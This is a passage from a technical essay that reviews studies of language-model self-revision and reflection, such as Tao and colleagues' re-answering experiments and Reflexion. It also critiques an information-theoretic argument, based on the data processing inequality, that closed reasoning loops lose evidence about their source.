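The advantage depends on finding errors early. If reflections on an n-step solution name only errors in the second half until they have eliminated all of those, the chance of a correct first step does not improve for 2^(n/2) attempts, or about a million when n is 40. If reflections come only a few steps late, the bound on the number of attempts grows exponentially with the delay. Flagging correct steps as errors does less harm, since the bound grows only in proportion to the number of false flags. Praise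 is riskier because raising the score of a wrong step always lowers the chance of success.

In the theory, reflection follows only incorrect attempts, and the process ends when a correct solution appears. The theorem therefore covers how many attempts it takes to produce a correct solution, but not how a language model without the true answer would recognise it. Huang and colleagues raised the same problem about stopping rules.

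Wolf and colleagues tested whether models can find early errors by inserting one mistake into chains of arithmetic and worked equations, then asking a small Qwen model to find the first wrong step. The model often identified the exact step but sometimes pointed to a later one. This supports the idea that models can find early errors, but a single arithmetic slip is easier to find than a mistaken assumption at the start of a long argument.

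### A second look at three tasks

If a model can find errors, it should improve when it sees its own answer again beside the question. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* with five models and with human annotators under the same instructions. Each model or person first answered a question, then reread it with an earlier answer and either kept or changed that answer. The source was therefore in the prompt both times.

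There were three tasks. For 908 film reviews, participants had to infer the rating from 1 to 10 that went with the text. For 709 multiple-choice items in mathematics, they had to choose which of four rationales matched a given answer. And for 250 questions about the order of events, they answered in their own words and a language model graded the answers. The table gives results for the first and second passes:

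| | Film ratings, squared error (lower is better) | Mathematics, accuracy | Order of events, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
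| Human average | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

The human annotators improved on all three tasks, while the models got worse at rating films and hardly changed on the other tasks. The annotators were non-expert workers in India, about 10 to 15 for each dataset.

Tao and colleagues compared revision with answering again from scratch, repeating each test ten times to separate the effect of seeing an earlier answer from ordinary variation. Revision made film ratings significantly worse for all five models. In mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly worse with revision, and the others showed no clear difference. The paper states that no model improved significantly on any task, but its table shows that Claude did when putting events in order. Its accuracy was 54.8% with revision and 53.0% without (p = 0.0018). This gain would remain significant after a standard correction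 for fifteen tests, though it amounts to only four or five questions out of 250.

More recent models did not do better. In an appendix on the mathematics task, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.78% to 96.36% on the second pass, and GPT-5.2 fell from 84.21% to 83.14%. Tao and colleagues ran these tests only five times, and the standard deviation between runs on the second pass was 0.50 points for GPT-5-mini and 0.75 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5-mini's drop is slightly smaller than its standard deviation, and GPT-5.2's is somewhat larger. They don't explain why GPT-5.2 scored more than twelve points below the smaller GPT-5-mini. The appendix is reasonable evidence that a second pass did not help these models, but weaker evidence that it harmed them.

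#### Who revises whose answer

The models' first answers might have been too poor to build on. To test this, Tao and colleagues had models revise one another's answers and those of humans, and had humans revise the models' answers. Human revisers made at least as many helpful changes as harmful ones in nearly every combination, even when the models' first answers were better than their own. Models mostly made one another's film ratings worse but tended to improve humans' ratings. In mathematics, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five models, improved a wide range of other participants' answers.

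Tao and colleagues conclude that a model revising an answer pulls it towards the one the model would have given itself. Revision therefore helps if the reviser is better at the task than the original writer, but a model has little to gain from revising its own answer.

Models also revised other participants' answers more often than their own, by a wider margin than humans did. The prompt described every earlier answer, including the model's own, as the work of "another annotator", so the models may simply have agreed with answers they would have given again, rather than shown favouritism.

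#### Noticing an error and fixing it

The models showed some ability to notice their mistakes. In mathematics, they revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones, but for film ratings the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

Self-critique may lower accuracy even when a model changes wrong answers more often than correct ones, if most of its answers are already correct. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, gets 800 right, and then changes 4% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. It loses 32 correct answers and changes 40 wrong ones. If it picks among the remaining three options at random, about 13 of those 40 will become correct, so the number of correct answers falls by about 19.

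Tao and colleagues then told the models whether each first answer was correct, without revealing the right one. Accuracy in mathematics rose for all five models, by 1.1 to 7.4 points over unaided revision. Much of the gain came from leaving correct answers alone, which the models now did at least 97% of the time. Being told that an answer was wrong helped much less. Random guessing among the other options would correct 33.3% of wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3%, Claude 37.2%, GPT-4o 33.4%, and Mistral and Llama only about 17%.

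More rounds of revision did not help. In tests of up to five rounds with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, nearly all of the change came in the first round. A temporary gain appeared only when the weaker model was given an answer from the stronger one.

#### Information gain and the wording of the prompt

Tao and colleagues report their results as "information gain" in bits. For multiple-choice questions, this is the change in log₂ of the share of ten runs that give the correct answer. For film ratings, it is ½ log₂(MSE₁/MSE₂), where MSE₁ and MSE₂ are the mean squared errors of the first and second passes. Claude's film ratings show a loss of about 0.18 bits. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure only re-expresses accuracy or squared error and adds no independent evidence. A negative value means the predictions got worse. It doesn't measure how much information an answer carries about the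 target, because mutual information can't be negative.

They conclude more broadly that self-conditioned revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer without external information. This is too strong as a general rule. In Bohnet and colleagues' experiment, plans improved by more than 20 points with no new information in the prompt. Even when a problem contains everything needed to solve it, a model can need a good deal of computation to find the answer.

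The instructions probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. Tao and colleagues asked their participants to agree or disagree with an earlier answer and to explain why in one or two sentences. Bohnet and colleagues made the model verify every action, and their gain almost disappeared when they replaced this with a general request. Tao and colleagues' prompt is closer to the general request, and it may also have encouraged needless disagreement. When they asked models to change a film rating only after identifying a specific error, the models revised far less often and the loss shrank but did not disappear.

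The tasks also differ. No written rule determines whether a review deserves a 7 or an 8, so a careful critic has little to check. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers and still gained almost nothing from a second pass, so a brief prompt is not the whole explanation.

### What reasoning models do with their reflections

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before its final answer. Such models often stop partway through a solution, write "Wait" and reconsider. DeepSeek-R1's developers trained it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct. The correct answer therefore provides external feedback during training, but the model no longer has that feedback afterwards.

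This training could teach a model to use its own reflections well. Wolf and colleagues show that if a model learns in stages to add one more attempt after its earlier ones, the best way to use noisy reflections is the rule for lowering scores described above. They present this as idealised and do not model the actual training algorithm. The result fits Kamoi and colleagues' finding that large-scale fine-tuning enables self-correction. It could also explain why a second pass added so little for DeepSeek-R1, which may have corrected many of the errors it could find before it gave its first answer.

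In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that many reflections inside a chain of thought merely confirm what the model has already written, usually after a correct step. In one of their examples, a model solves a problem about arranging books on a shelf, double-checks the calculation and confirms that it was right.

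Liu and colleagues noticed that models were less certain when they began such a reflection, and were often about as likely to continue with the solution as to write "Wait". They therefore blocked the word whenever the model gave it a low probability. This shortened output by 18.7% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and by 8.4% to 14.3% for four larger reasoning models, with almost no change in accuracy.

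A check that finds no error isn't necessarily wasted, since nobody knows in advance what it will find. But if these checks had often caught mistakes, removing them should have lowered accuracy. The experiment can't show that every blocked reflection was a confirmation, because the language model that sorted reflections into types agreed with human labels only 80.6% of the time. Blocking "Wait" also removes some reflections of other kinds and leaves the model free to reconsider in different words.

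Wolf and colleagues measured the value of reflections more directly. They had two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 work on problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. They cut off the chains of thought at various points and had the model give a final answer 100 times from each point. The share of correct answers shows how close the model is to a solution at that point.

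In chains that ended in success, most reflections barely changed this share, some lowered it, and a few raised it greatly. In a related test, the researchers made the model reconsider its answer in explicit rounds. On some problems the success rate rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, while on others it stayed the same or fell. A few reflections can therefore turn a failing solution into a successful one, but most do not.

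Many failed chains returned to a line of reasoning that the model had already rejected. When the models always chose the most likely next word, this happened in 83% of the smallest model's failed chains, and in 52% and 44% of those from the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Sampling words randomly reduced these figures to 48%, 38% and 28%. In these cases, the model had correctly identified an error and then repeated it, even though the problem and its own objection were still in the prompt.

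## What does information theory say about a loop that never rereads its source?

In the revision experiments, the question and its evidence stayed in the prompt, so the model could always reread them. Shin's argument concerns a closed loop, in which the model reads the source once and then only its own output. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, which shows that a closed loop cannot gain information about its source. Shin also claims that the loop must lose information under certain common conditions, but this part of the argument contains errors.

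### Measuring information in bits

One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, or about any yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once someone knows Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

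I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Suppose a waterworks pump can fail in four equally likely ways, so the uncertainty about the cause is 2 bits. A note that always narrows the cause down to two of the four removes one of those bits, so the note and the cause share 1 bit of mutual information.

Mutual information is the same in both directions and never negative. It is zero only when the two variables are independent, and it can't exceed the entropy of either one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves these properties. Mutual information doesn't depend on wording, so an answer translated into Latin carries exactly as much information as before, as long as a reader could translate it back.

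Mutual information is a property of a probability distribution, not of a single text. If only one pump report were possible, there would be no uncertainty about it, so no answer could carry information about it. To apply the measure to a loop, we have to imagine all the reports the waterworks might have written, each with its own probability, and run the loop on them. Mutual information then measures how well a reader of the output could tell which report went in. It is an average over all these cases, so a single run may still recover a lost detail by a lucky guess.

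### Why processing adds nothing

Three variables form a Markov chain X → Y → Z if Z depends on X only through Y. Once someone knows Y, learning Z tells them nothing more about X, so I(X; Z | Y) = 0. For any such chain, the data processing inequality holds:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information. The information that a pair (Y, Z) carries about X equals what one member of the pair gives, plus what the other adds once the first is known. Either member can come first:

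I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y)

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

In a Markov chain, the term I(X; Z | Y) is zero. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

I(X; Z) = I(X; Y) − I(X; Y | Z).

Conditional mutual information is an average of ordinary mutual information, so it can't be negative, and the inequality follows.

The last equation also gives the exact size of the loss, I(X; Y | Z), which is the information about X that a reader who already has Z would gain from Y. If it is zero, the step from Y to Z has lost no information about X.

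### Shin's theorem and its conditions

Let E be the evidence, O⁰ the first output and Oᵗ the output after t further steps. In Shin's Theorem 1, these form a Markov chain

E → O⁰ → O¹ → O² → …

and the data processing inequality then gives I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E; Oᵗ) at every step. Shin lists four conditions for this:

1. Every step uses the same model weights.
2. The evidence enters once, at the start, and never again.
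3. Each output depends only on the previous output and the weights.
4. The rule that combines the outputs of several agents treats them all alike.

The proof uses only the third condition, that each output depends only on its predecessor. This condition implies the second, because such an output can't also depend on a fresh look at the evidence. The proof doesn't require the models to share weights or the agents to have equal standing. A chain of ten different models obeys the same inequality, although Shin says the bound weakens when different models take turns.

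The theorem puts the inequality inside an expectation, as if I(E; Oᵗ) varied from run to run. For a given loop and distribution of evidence, I(E; Oᵗ) is a fixed number, so the expectation is harmless but unnecessary. Treating this number as random matters more later in the paper, where Shin uses theorems about random sequences to say that an open loop's faithfulness converges in every run. Since the sequence consists of fixed numbers that don't vary between runs, the mathematics guarantees nothing about any individual run.

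#### One agent or several

Shin wrote the theorem for debates between copies of one model, where Oᵗ is everything the agents write in round t. Individual agents can still gain information from one another. Suppose a source contains two independent yes-or-no findings, and two agents each report one of them, chosen at random. Each report carries 1 bit about the source. Half the time the agents choose different findings, so together they carry 1.5 bits on average. If each agent then reads the other's report and writes down everything in both, the average per agent rises from 1 bit to 1.5, while the joint total stays the same.

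Shin acknowledges that the joint and average quantities differ, and states the theorem for the joint one. But the paper uses the average to define the "Debate Trap", in which accuracy is maintained while faithfulness falls, so the theorem does not limit the quantity in that definition. When a single model revises its own answer, the two quantities are the same and this problem doesn't arise.

### One bit, copied with errors

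A small example shows how quickly a closed loop can lose evidence. Suppose the source contains one fact with two equally likely values, such as whether the technician found metal in the oil. At each step the model copies the fact from its last output, and it gets the copy wrong 10% of the time.

After two copies, the fact is wrong if exactly one of the copies went wrong, since a second mistake would undo the first. The probability is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. After n copies, the error rate is

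eₙ = (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / 2,

and the surviving information is 1 − h(eₙ) bits, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e.

| Copies | Error rate | Surviving information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.531 bits |
| 2 | 18.0% | 0.320 bits |
| 3 | 24.4% | 0.198 bits |
| 5 | 33.6% | 0.079 bits |

Information falls much faster than accuracy. After five copies, the fact is still right two times out of three, but more than nine-tenths of the original bit is gone. For this kind of noise, a stronger version of the data processing inequality limits the fraction of information that each copy can keep. MIT OpenCourseWare gives that limit as (1 − 2δ)², where δ is the error rate of one step. At a 10% error rate, each further copy keeps at most 64% of the information in the previous one.

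Lost bits put a limit on every later reader, however capable. The limit is called Fano's inequality, and Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves it for a guess among any finite number of possibilities. If pₑ is the probability of a wrong guess about X from the data Y, and X has k possible values, then

h(pₑ) + pₑ log₂(k − 1) ≥ H(X | Y).

In the pump failure example, the four causes are equally likely, so identifying the right one takes 2 bits. If the model's latest answer carries only 1 of those bits, the inequality implies that anyone naming the cause from that answer alone will be wrong at least 19% of the time. A stronger model can't do better without the report or some other outside help.

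#### Five fresh readings

Suppose the model instead reads the source five times, with each reading independently wrong 10% of the time, and takes the majority answer. That answer is wrong only if at least three readings are wrong, which happens in 0.86% of cases, compared with an error rate of 33.6% after five steps of copying its own copies.

A real model's readings are not independent. Shin makes this point about debates, where copies of one model that read the same text give correlated answers. Suppose one report in twenty is worded so that the model always misreads it, and random errors on the rest bring its overall error rate to 10%. The majority of five readings will then be wrong 5.1% of the time, about six times the rate for independent readings. If every error came from misleading wording, voting would not help at all. Rereading protects against copying errors, but much less against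 a passage that the model consistently misunderstands.

### The theorem allows a loop to lose nothing

Under the inequality, information about the source can stay constant but cannot increase. A model keeps all the information in its last answer if it copies that answer exactly or paraphrases it without changing any fact. The 10% error rate in the copying example is an assumption about the copier, since Theorem 1 does not provide an error rate. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real loop loses evidence, and how fast.

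Shin tries to close this gap with a second clause, under which the loss is strict whenever the step from one output to the next is non-injective, meaning that it can turn two different inputs into the same output. Majority votes and summaries do this. But merging inputs loses evidence only if the difference between them was related to the evidence.

Suppose the model's first note reads "metal in the oil; coin came up heads", where the coin is irrelevant to the pump. If the next step drops the coin result, that step is non-injective, because a note with heads and a note with tails lead to the same output. The new note still carries the whole bit about the oil, so a non-injective step does not always lose evidence about the pump.

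A summary that keeps everything relevant is called a sufficient statistic. One of Tulsiani's exercises involves a coin with one of two known biases, chosen at random. Someone tosses it n times and records only the number of heads. Many sequences of tosses can give the same total, but the total contains exactly as much information about the bias as the full sequence does.

The five independent readings of the oil finding work the same way. The full sequence of yes-or-no readings has 32 possible values and carries 0.957 bits about the fact. The number of yeses has only six possible values but carries the same 0.957 bits. The majority verdict carries slightly less, 0.929 bits, because it doesn't distinguish a unanimous vote from a three-to-two vote.

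Shin also gives a formula for the size of the loss, but it contradicts the clause it is meant to support. If f is the merging step, then according to the formula, the loss is at least the average divergence between the distribution of Oᵗ given both E and f(Oᵗ) and its distribution given f(Oᵗ) alone. Divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. This average equals I(E; Oᵗ | f(Oᵗ)), the exact loss from the proof above. It is also zero when the discarded part has no further connection with the evidence, as with the coin, although Shin says it is zero only when f merges nothing.

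In practice, a step that reduces several long arguments to a majority vote usually discards some detail that depended on the evidence, and when it does, Shin's conclusion is right for that step. But the conclusion doesn't follow from merging alone, so it has to be shown for each kind of step by checking what was dropped.

### Keeping a record and rereading the source

Theorem 2 is Shin's companion result for open loops. At each step, the model has direct access to the evidence E as it writes new text Aᵗ⁺¹, which it adds to what it already has, so Oᵗ⁺¹ = (Oᵗ, Aᵗ⁺¹). Shin concludes that I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≥ I(E; Oᵗ) and presents this as the benefit of re-injecting the source.

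The inequality is correct, but it has nothing to do with re-injection. By the chain rule,

I(E; Oᵗ, Aᵗ⁺¹) = I(E; Oᵗ) + I(E; Aᵗ⁺¹ | Oᵗ),

and the last term can't be negative, whatever the new text is. A model could append last week's lottery numbers and the theorem would still hold. Nothing is lost because the old output is still there in full.

Rereading makes a gain possible. If the new text comes only from the old output, the last term is exactly zero. If it comes from the source, the term is positive whenever the text contains something about the source that the record lacked. Retention and rereading are separate design choices, and they combine as follows:

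| | Source not read again | Source read again |
|---|---|---|
| New text joins a complete record | Information stays the same | Information stays the same or rises |
| New text replaces the last output | Information stays the same or falls | Information can rise or fall |

A closed loop that only adds to its record therefore loses nothing, while an open loop that rewrites its answer from scratch can lose evidence even with the source in view. Suppose an answer about the pump cites the nine days of vibration. The model then rereads the report, focuses on the oil, and writes a new answer that mentions only the metal flakes. If the old answer isn't kept, the vibration finding is lost, at least until the model looks for it again.

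The same distinction affects Shin's Lemma 2, which applies Theorem 2 to Evidence-Grounded Socratic Reasoning (EGSR), a procedure in which the model asks questions about a draft and checks the answers against the source. The lemma assumes that every new output contains the previous one. But Shin also describes EGSR as removing or qualifying claims that fail the check, and as revising its verdict after each iteration. An answer without the removed claim doesn't contain the earlier answer, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that version of the procedure. Removing the claim may well be right anyway, since a reader is usually better off without a false statement.

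### A small verdict can still have good support

Proposition 1 concerns protocols that end in a vote. If there are K possible verdicts, the verdict carries at most log₂ K bits about the evidence, however much evidence there was. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most 1 bit, and a choice between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" at most about 1.58. The bound is correct because the mutual information between the evidence and the verdict can't exceed the verdict's entropy.

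From this cap, Shin infers that the Supported Faithfulness Score (SFS), the measure used in the paper's experiments, must fall to zero. The score splits a text into N separate claims and averages their support:

SFS = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N.

Each sᵢ is the similarity between the claim and the evidence passage that best supports it, or zero if that passage does not entail the claim.

A cap on bits doesn't determine this average. Suppose the model must choose one of four verdicts, and one of them is the sentence "The pump stopped because a bearing wore out." The output can carry no more than 2 bits, but this sentence makes a claim that the report directly supports, so its score could be close to 1. If the model instead outputs the letter B, which stands for the same verdict, anyone with the list of verdicts gets the same information, but there is no claim to check and Shin treats the score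 as zero.

The score can also rise even when the loop cannot add information about the source. For example, an answer with two fully supported claims and two unsupported ones scores 0.5, and deleting the unsupported claims raises the score to 1. A model could delete them without rereading the source, perhaps because they sounded doubtful, and the data processing inequality would still hold. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't rule out an improving score in a closed loop.

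Shin states in the results section that SFS does not directly estimate mutual information, and calls the agreement between theory and measurement empirical. But the method section wrongly describes the score as the quantity that Theorem 1 bounds. A falling score is evidence about how well a model's claims are supported, and it needs a separate explanation.

### Detail that the answer does not need

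Theorem 1 counts every detail of the source, including those irrelevant to the question. Suppose a report lists twenty independent yes-or-no readings, or 20 bits in all, and someone asks whether the seventh was high. If the first answer lists all twenty readings and the revision gives only the seventh, the revision discards 19 of the 20 bits but still fully answers the question.

Accuracy depends on I(Y; Oᵗ), the information the output Oᵗ carries about the correct answer Y, rather than on I(E; Oᵗ), the information it carries about the source evidence E. In a closed loop neither can increase, but I(E; Oᵗ) can fall a long way while I(Y; Oᵗ) stays constant. A summary that preserves I(Y; Oᵗ) is sufficient for the current question but may not be for the next. For example, if the summary omits the twelfth reading in the source, the revised answer is no help with a later question about that reading.

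The evidence an output has to preserve depends largely on what its reader needs. A manager who only needs to know which part to order can do without the vibration readings, but one who has to judge whether the diagnosis is sound needs them in the output because they support it.

### Information that takes work to extract

The most serious objection to reading the theorem as a limit on self-critique is that mutual information measures what an ideal reader with unlimited computing power could learn from a text. Actual models and people have limited computing power, so a text can contain an answer that they can't extract.

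*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could break the code, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. But a reader with realistic computing power can learn almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds no mutual information, but it makes much of the existing information usable.

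Their measure starts from a set V of prediction rules that a reader is able to apply. Each rule f turns a text x into probabilities for the possible answers, and f[x](y) is the probability it gives to answer y. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best available rule:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all rules f in V.

Usable information is the improvement over having no text at all:

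I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if the set of rules V includes every possible rule. With a restricted V, processing can increase usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer applies. Shin points out that Theorem 1 also holds for a wider family of measures, the f-divergences, but usable information is not one of them.

A second example shows how writing out intermediate steps can help. A waterworks report lists ten valves, each open or closed with equal probability, and someone asks whether the number of open valves is odd. The list determines the answer, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. But a reader who can look at only one entry before answering has zero usable information, because the other nine valves are as likely to make the total odd as even.

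Suppose the model goes down the list and writes after each valve whether the count so far is odd or even. Each entry depends only on that valve and the previous entry. The reader can now answer correctly every time by looking at the last entry. Usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information with the answer has stayed at 1 bit.

If the model then keeps only the word "odd" or "even", its output carries 1 bit about the report, compared with 10 bits for the full list. In a closed loop, information about the evidence, I(E; Oᵗ), can therefore fall by nine-tenths even when the reasoning is useful, because the output now gives the answer to a reader who couldn't work it out before.

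*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats the rule that deterministic processing can't create information as an apparent paradox, which arises partly because the classical theory assumes observers with unlimited computing power. It proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and argues that computation can increase this amount.

Computation still can't replace missing evidence. If the model's record omits one of the ten valves, the other nine provide no information about whether the total is odd. The record and the answer are then independent, and Xu and colleagues prove that independence makes usable information zero for any set of rules.

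Usable information is also easier to estimate. Estimating mutual information for long texts is notoriously difficult, and Shin describes it as an open problem for language models. Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information from a sample with a known margin of error, provided that the set of rules is not too complex. An experimenter could train a reader to recover facts about the source from each successive output and measure how the reader's predictions change. Two experimenters with different readers could get different figures for the same loop.

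### Can revision reduce uncertainty?

Tao and colleagues, who had models revise their answers with the question still in view, argue that self-conditioned revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the correct answer without external information. The difference between the two kinds of information also explains what is wrong with this claim. It is true of mutual information, but for a reason that makes it nearly trivial.

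Let x be the question, y* the correct answer and ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ the model's answer after revision k. Tao and colleagues define the information gain as

ΔI⁽ᵏ⁾ = I(y*; ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ | x, ŷ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾).

The new answer depends only on the question, the previous answer and the randomness of sampling. Someone with the question, the previous answer and unlimited computing power can therefore learn nothing more about y* from the new answer. The information gain is zero for every model and revision prompt, even if accuracy rises from 0% to 100%.

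They estimate the change in how well the model answers, in bits. For example, a rise from five correct runs in ten to eight counts as a gain of log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. This measure is closer in spirit to usable information, since it depends on what a particular model can do with the text it is given.

Tao and colleagues call their claim a falsifiable prediction, but no experiment could falsify it for the gain they define. The claim is testable for the quantity they estimate, and the gains in Bohnet and colleagues' planning experiments are evidence against it. A description of a block puzzle determines which plans are valid, so the model needed more computation, rather than more information, to improve on its first plans.

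Film ratings are different, because a review doesn't fully determine the score its author gave. Revision can't remove that uncertainty without outside information, though it might still correct a poor reading of the review.

Xu and colleagues require that V always include the option of ignoring the text. A text that a reader can ignore should never hurt, so their measure can't be negative. A real model, however, may fail to ignore a misleading draft. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a related measure for individual cases, which can be negative when the model would do better without the input. The models' losses on film ratings fit this description.

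One way to diagnose a failed loop is to give the same prompt to a more capable reader. If that reader can find the answer, the prompt contained the evidence and the original model failed to use it, so more careful checking might help. If several strong readers fail, the evidence may be missing, and rereading the source makes sense.

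## Do Reflexion and ordinary chains of thought fit that argument?

The data processing inequality limits a loop only if the loop is closed, and Shin gives two different answers about whether Reflexion is closed. In the text of *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin writes that Reflexion-style self-critique, read as a closed loop, "may instantiate the same structural risk" when it keeps building on earlier reasoning without re-injecting the source. In the accompanying grid, Shin omits that qualification, lists Reflexion and single-agent chain-of-thought among five methods that meet all four conditions of Theorem 1, and concludes that the theorem applies to them.

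Shin refers readers to an appendix for the full check, but the appendix only repeats the grid. The paper's conclusion returns to the cautious version. In a list of earlier research, Shin also equates the external evidence in EGSR, the paper's own open-loop method, with the environmental feedback a Reflexion agent receives. That would make Reflexion an open loop too. None of the paper's 16 experimental conditions includes Reflexion, so its data can't show whether Reflexion fits the argument.

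The cautious version is hard to dispute, because the theorem applies to any loop that never rereads its source, whatever the method is called. The stronger claim, in the grid, is about actual methods, and we can check it by looking at what each one puts in the prompt.

### Checking the four conditions

Reflexion meets the conditions on shared weights and equal treatment of agents, but the proof needs neither. A loop that never rereads its source is closed whatever kind of network runs it. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks with different weights, should therefore not be exempt in the grid.

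The other two conditions are that the source enters only once and that each output depends only on the one before, and Reflexion meets neither. One of Shinn and colleagues' logs shows why this matters. The agent had a passage about Hari Bahadur Basnet, a Nepalese politician with an M.Sc. in Engineering, and another about Master of Science degrees in general. When asked for the field of his degree, it answered "Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine" and learned that this was incorrect.

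The agent wrote in its reflection that it had misunderstood the question and should have looked for a specific field, but it did not name one. On the second trial, the prompt included the passages again, and the agent found the sentence about Basnet and answered "Engineering". The prompt also included its previous attempt, but that contained only the list of three fields, so without the passages the agent would have had to guess which field was right.

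The table applies the same check to seven systems.

| System | Does the source enter again? | What carries over from earlier steps? | Closed with respect to the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, household tasks | Task statement at every trial, plus new observations | Up to three reflections | Not for the task; for past trials, yes, unless the agent observes the same thing again |
| Reflexion, Wikipedia questions with supplied passages | Question and passages at every trial | Up to three reflections, in some versions also the last attempt | No |
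| Reflexion, programming | Function signature with its description, plus new test results | Last program and last reflection | No |
| Loop fed only its last answer | No | Last answer | Yes |
| One continuous chain of thought | It stays in the prompt throughout | All earlier steps | No |
| Chain whose early part a summary replaces | Only if it is outside the replaced part, or the agent can reopen it | Summary and later steps | Yes, for anything that existed only in the replaced part |
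| Markov-style reasoning that clears earlier steps | No | A rewritten question | Yes |

The entry for programming involves a small inference, because the Reflexion paper's prompt outline doesn't list the task description separately. However, the prompt's instructions refer to a signature that the user provides, and in the paper's sample that signature includes the description and two examples.

### Reflexion's memory of past trials

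The household agent is a mixed case, because it reads the task afresh at every trial but knows earlier trials only through its reflections.

Let τ₁ be the record of the first trial, m the reflection on it, T the task prompt and a₂ the agent's first action in the second trial. The agent chooses a₂ before it has observed anything new inside the room, so τ₁ can influence a₂ only through m. The data processing inequality then gives

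I(τ₁; a₂ | T) ≤ I(τ₁; m | T).

Shin's argument holds for that first action, but not for anything the agent then observes again. In the example with the mug and the desk lamp, the simulation listed the lamp again when the agent returned to desk 1. If the reflection had given the wrong desk, the agent could have discovered the mistake by looking.

In the first trial, the agent had also seen a keychain in drawer 6, but its reflection left this out. If the agent needed the keychain in the second trial, it would have to search for it again. This would take a few more actions, but it would work because the simulation resets the room to the same state each time.

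Outside a simulation, some observations can't be repeated. Inspecting a pump's bearing again tomorrow won't recover last night's vibration reading. If that reading was recorded only in a trajectory the agent no longer sees, the agent loses it unless the reflection includes it.

The same observation may also have to be rewritten several times to stay in the prompt. By the fifth trial, the household agent's prompt no longer includes the first reflection, so a fact that the agent saw only in the first trial is available only if a later reflection repeated it. The Self-Reflection model can copy the fact from earlier reflections, but it can't check the copy against the original because the only trajectory it receives is the latest one. For that fact, Reflexion works like the answer-only loop, even though it shows the task again in every trial.

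### Why a chain of thought is not closed

While a model writes a chain of thought, its prompt stays in the context window. If E is the source and r₁, …, r_k are the tokens written so far, the model draws the next token from

p(r_{k+1} | E, r₁, …, r_k).

The source remains one of the inputs at every step, so the condition that each step depends only on the previous output fails. The condition that the source enters only once holds only in the literal sense that nobody pastes it in a second time. This may be why the grid looks plausible.

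A chain of thought forms a Markov chain if we define its state as the whole context, S_k = (E, r₁, …, r_k), since the next context depends only on the current one. But this state contains the source E, so I(E; S_k) equals H(E) at every step and no information about the source is lost. The state can lose that information only if we leave E out of it, and then the Markov property no longer holds.

#### A method that does clear its earlier steps

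Shin cites *Markov Chain of Thought for Efficient Mathematical Reasoning* to support the Markov reading of ordinary chains of thought, and attributes it to Hao. The paper with that title is by Yang, Liao and Fan (2024). It introduces a special method that has the Markov property and contrasts it with ordinary multi-step reasoning, which can access everything that came before.

In this method, the model solves one step of a problem with a short explanation and some Python code. It then rewrites what remains as a new, simpler question and clears everything earlier from its context. Suppose a shop has 40 boxes of 12 pens, sells 150 pens and packs the rest in sixes. After the first step, the question becomes how many packs of six a shop can fill if it has 480 pens and sells 150. The numbers 40 and 12 are no longer in the context, so if the model had multiplied them wrongly, no later step could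 find the error by returning to the original problem.

The Python interpreter returns results that the model did not write, but these results follow from the model's own program. Running the program therefore adds no information about the original problem beyond what the program already contained.

Even so, Yang and colleagues report that its accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary multi-step reasoning, and that it was 1.9 times as fast on average. They acknowledge that clearing the context can let errors propagate, but found that models with access to all their earlier steps did not necessarily correct more errors.

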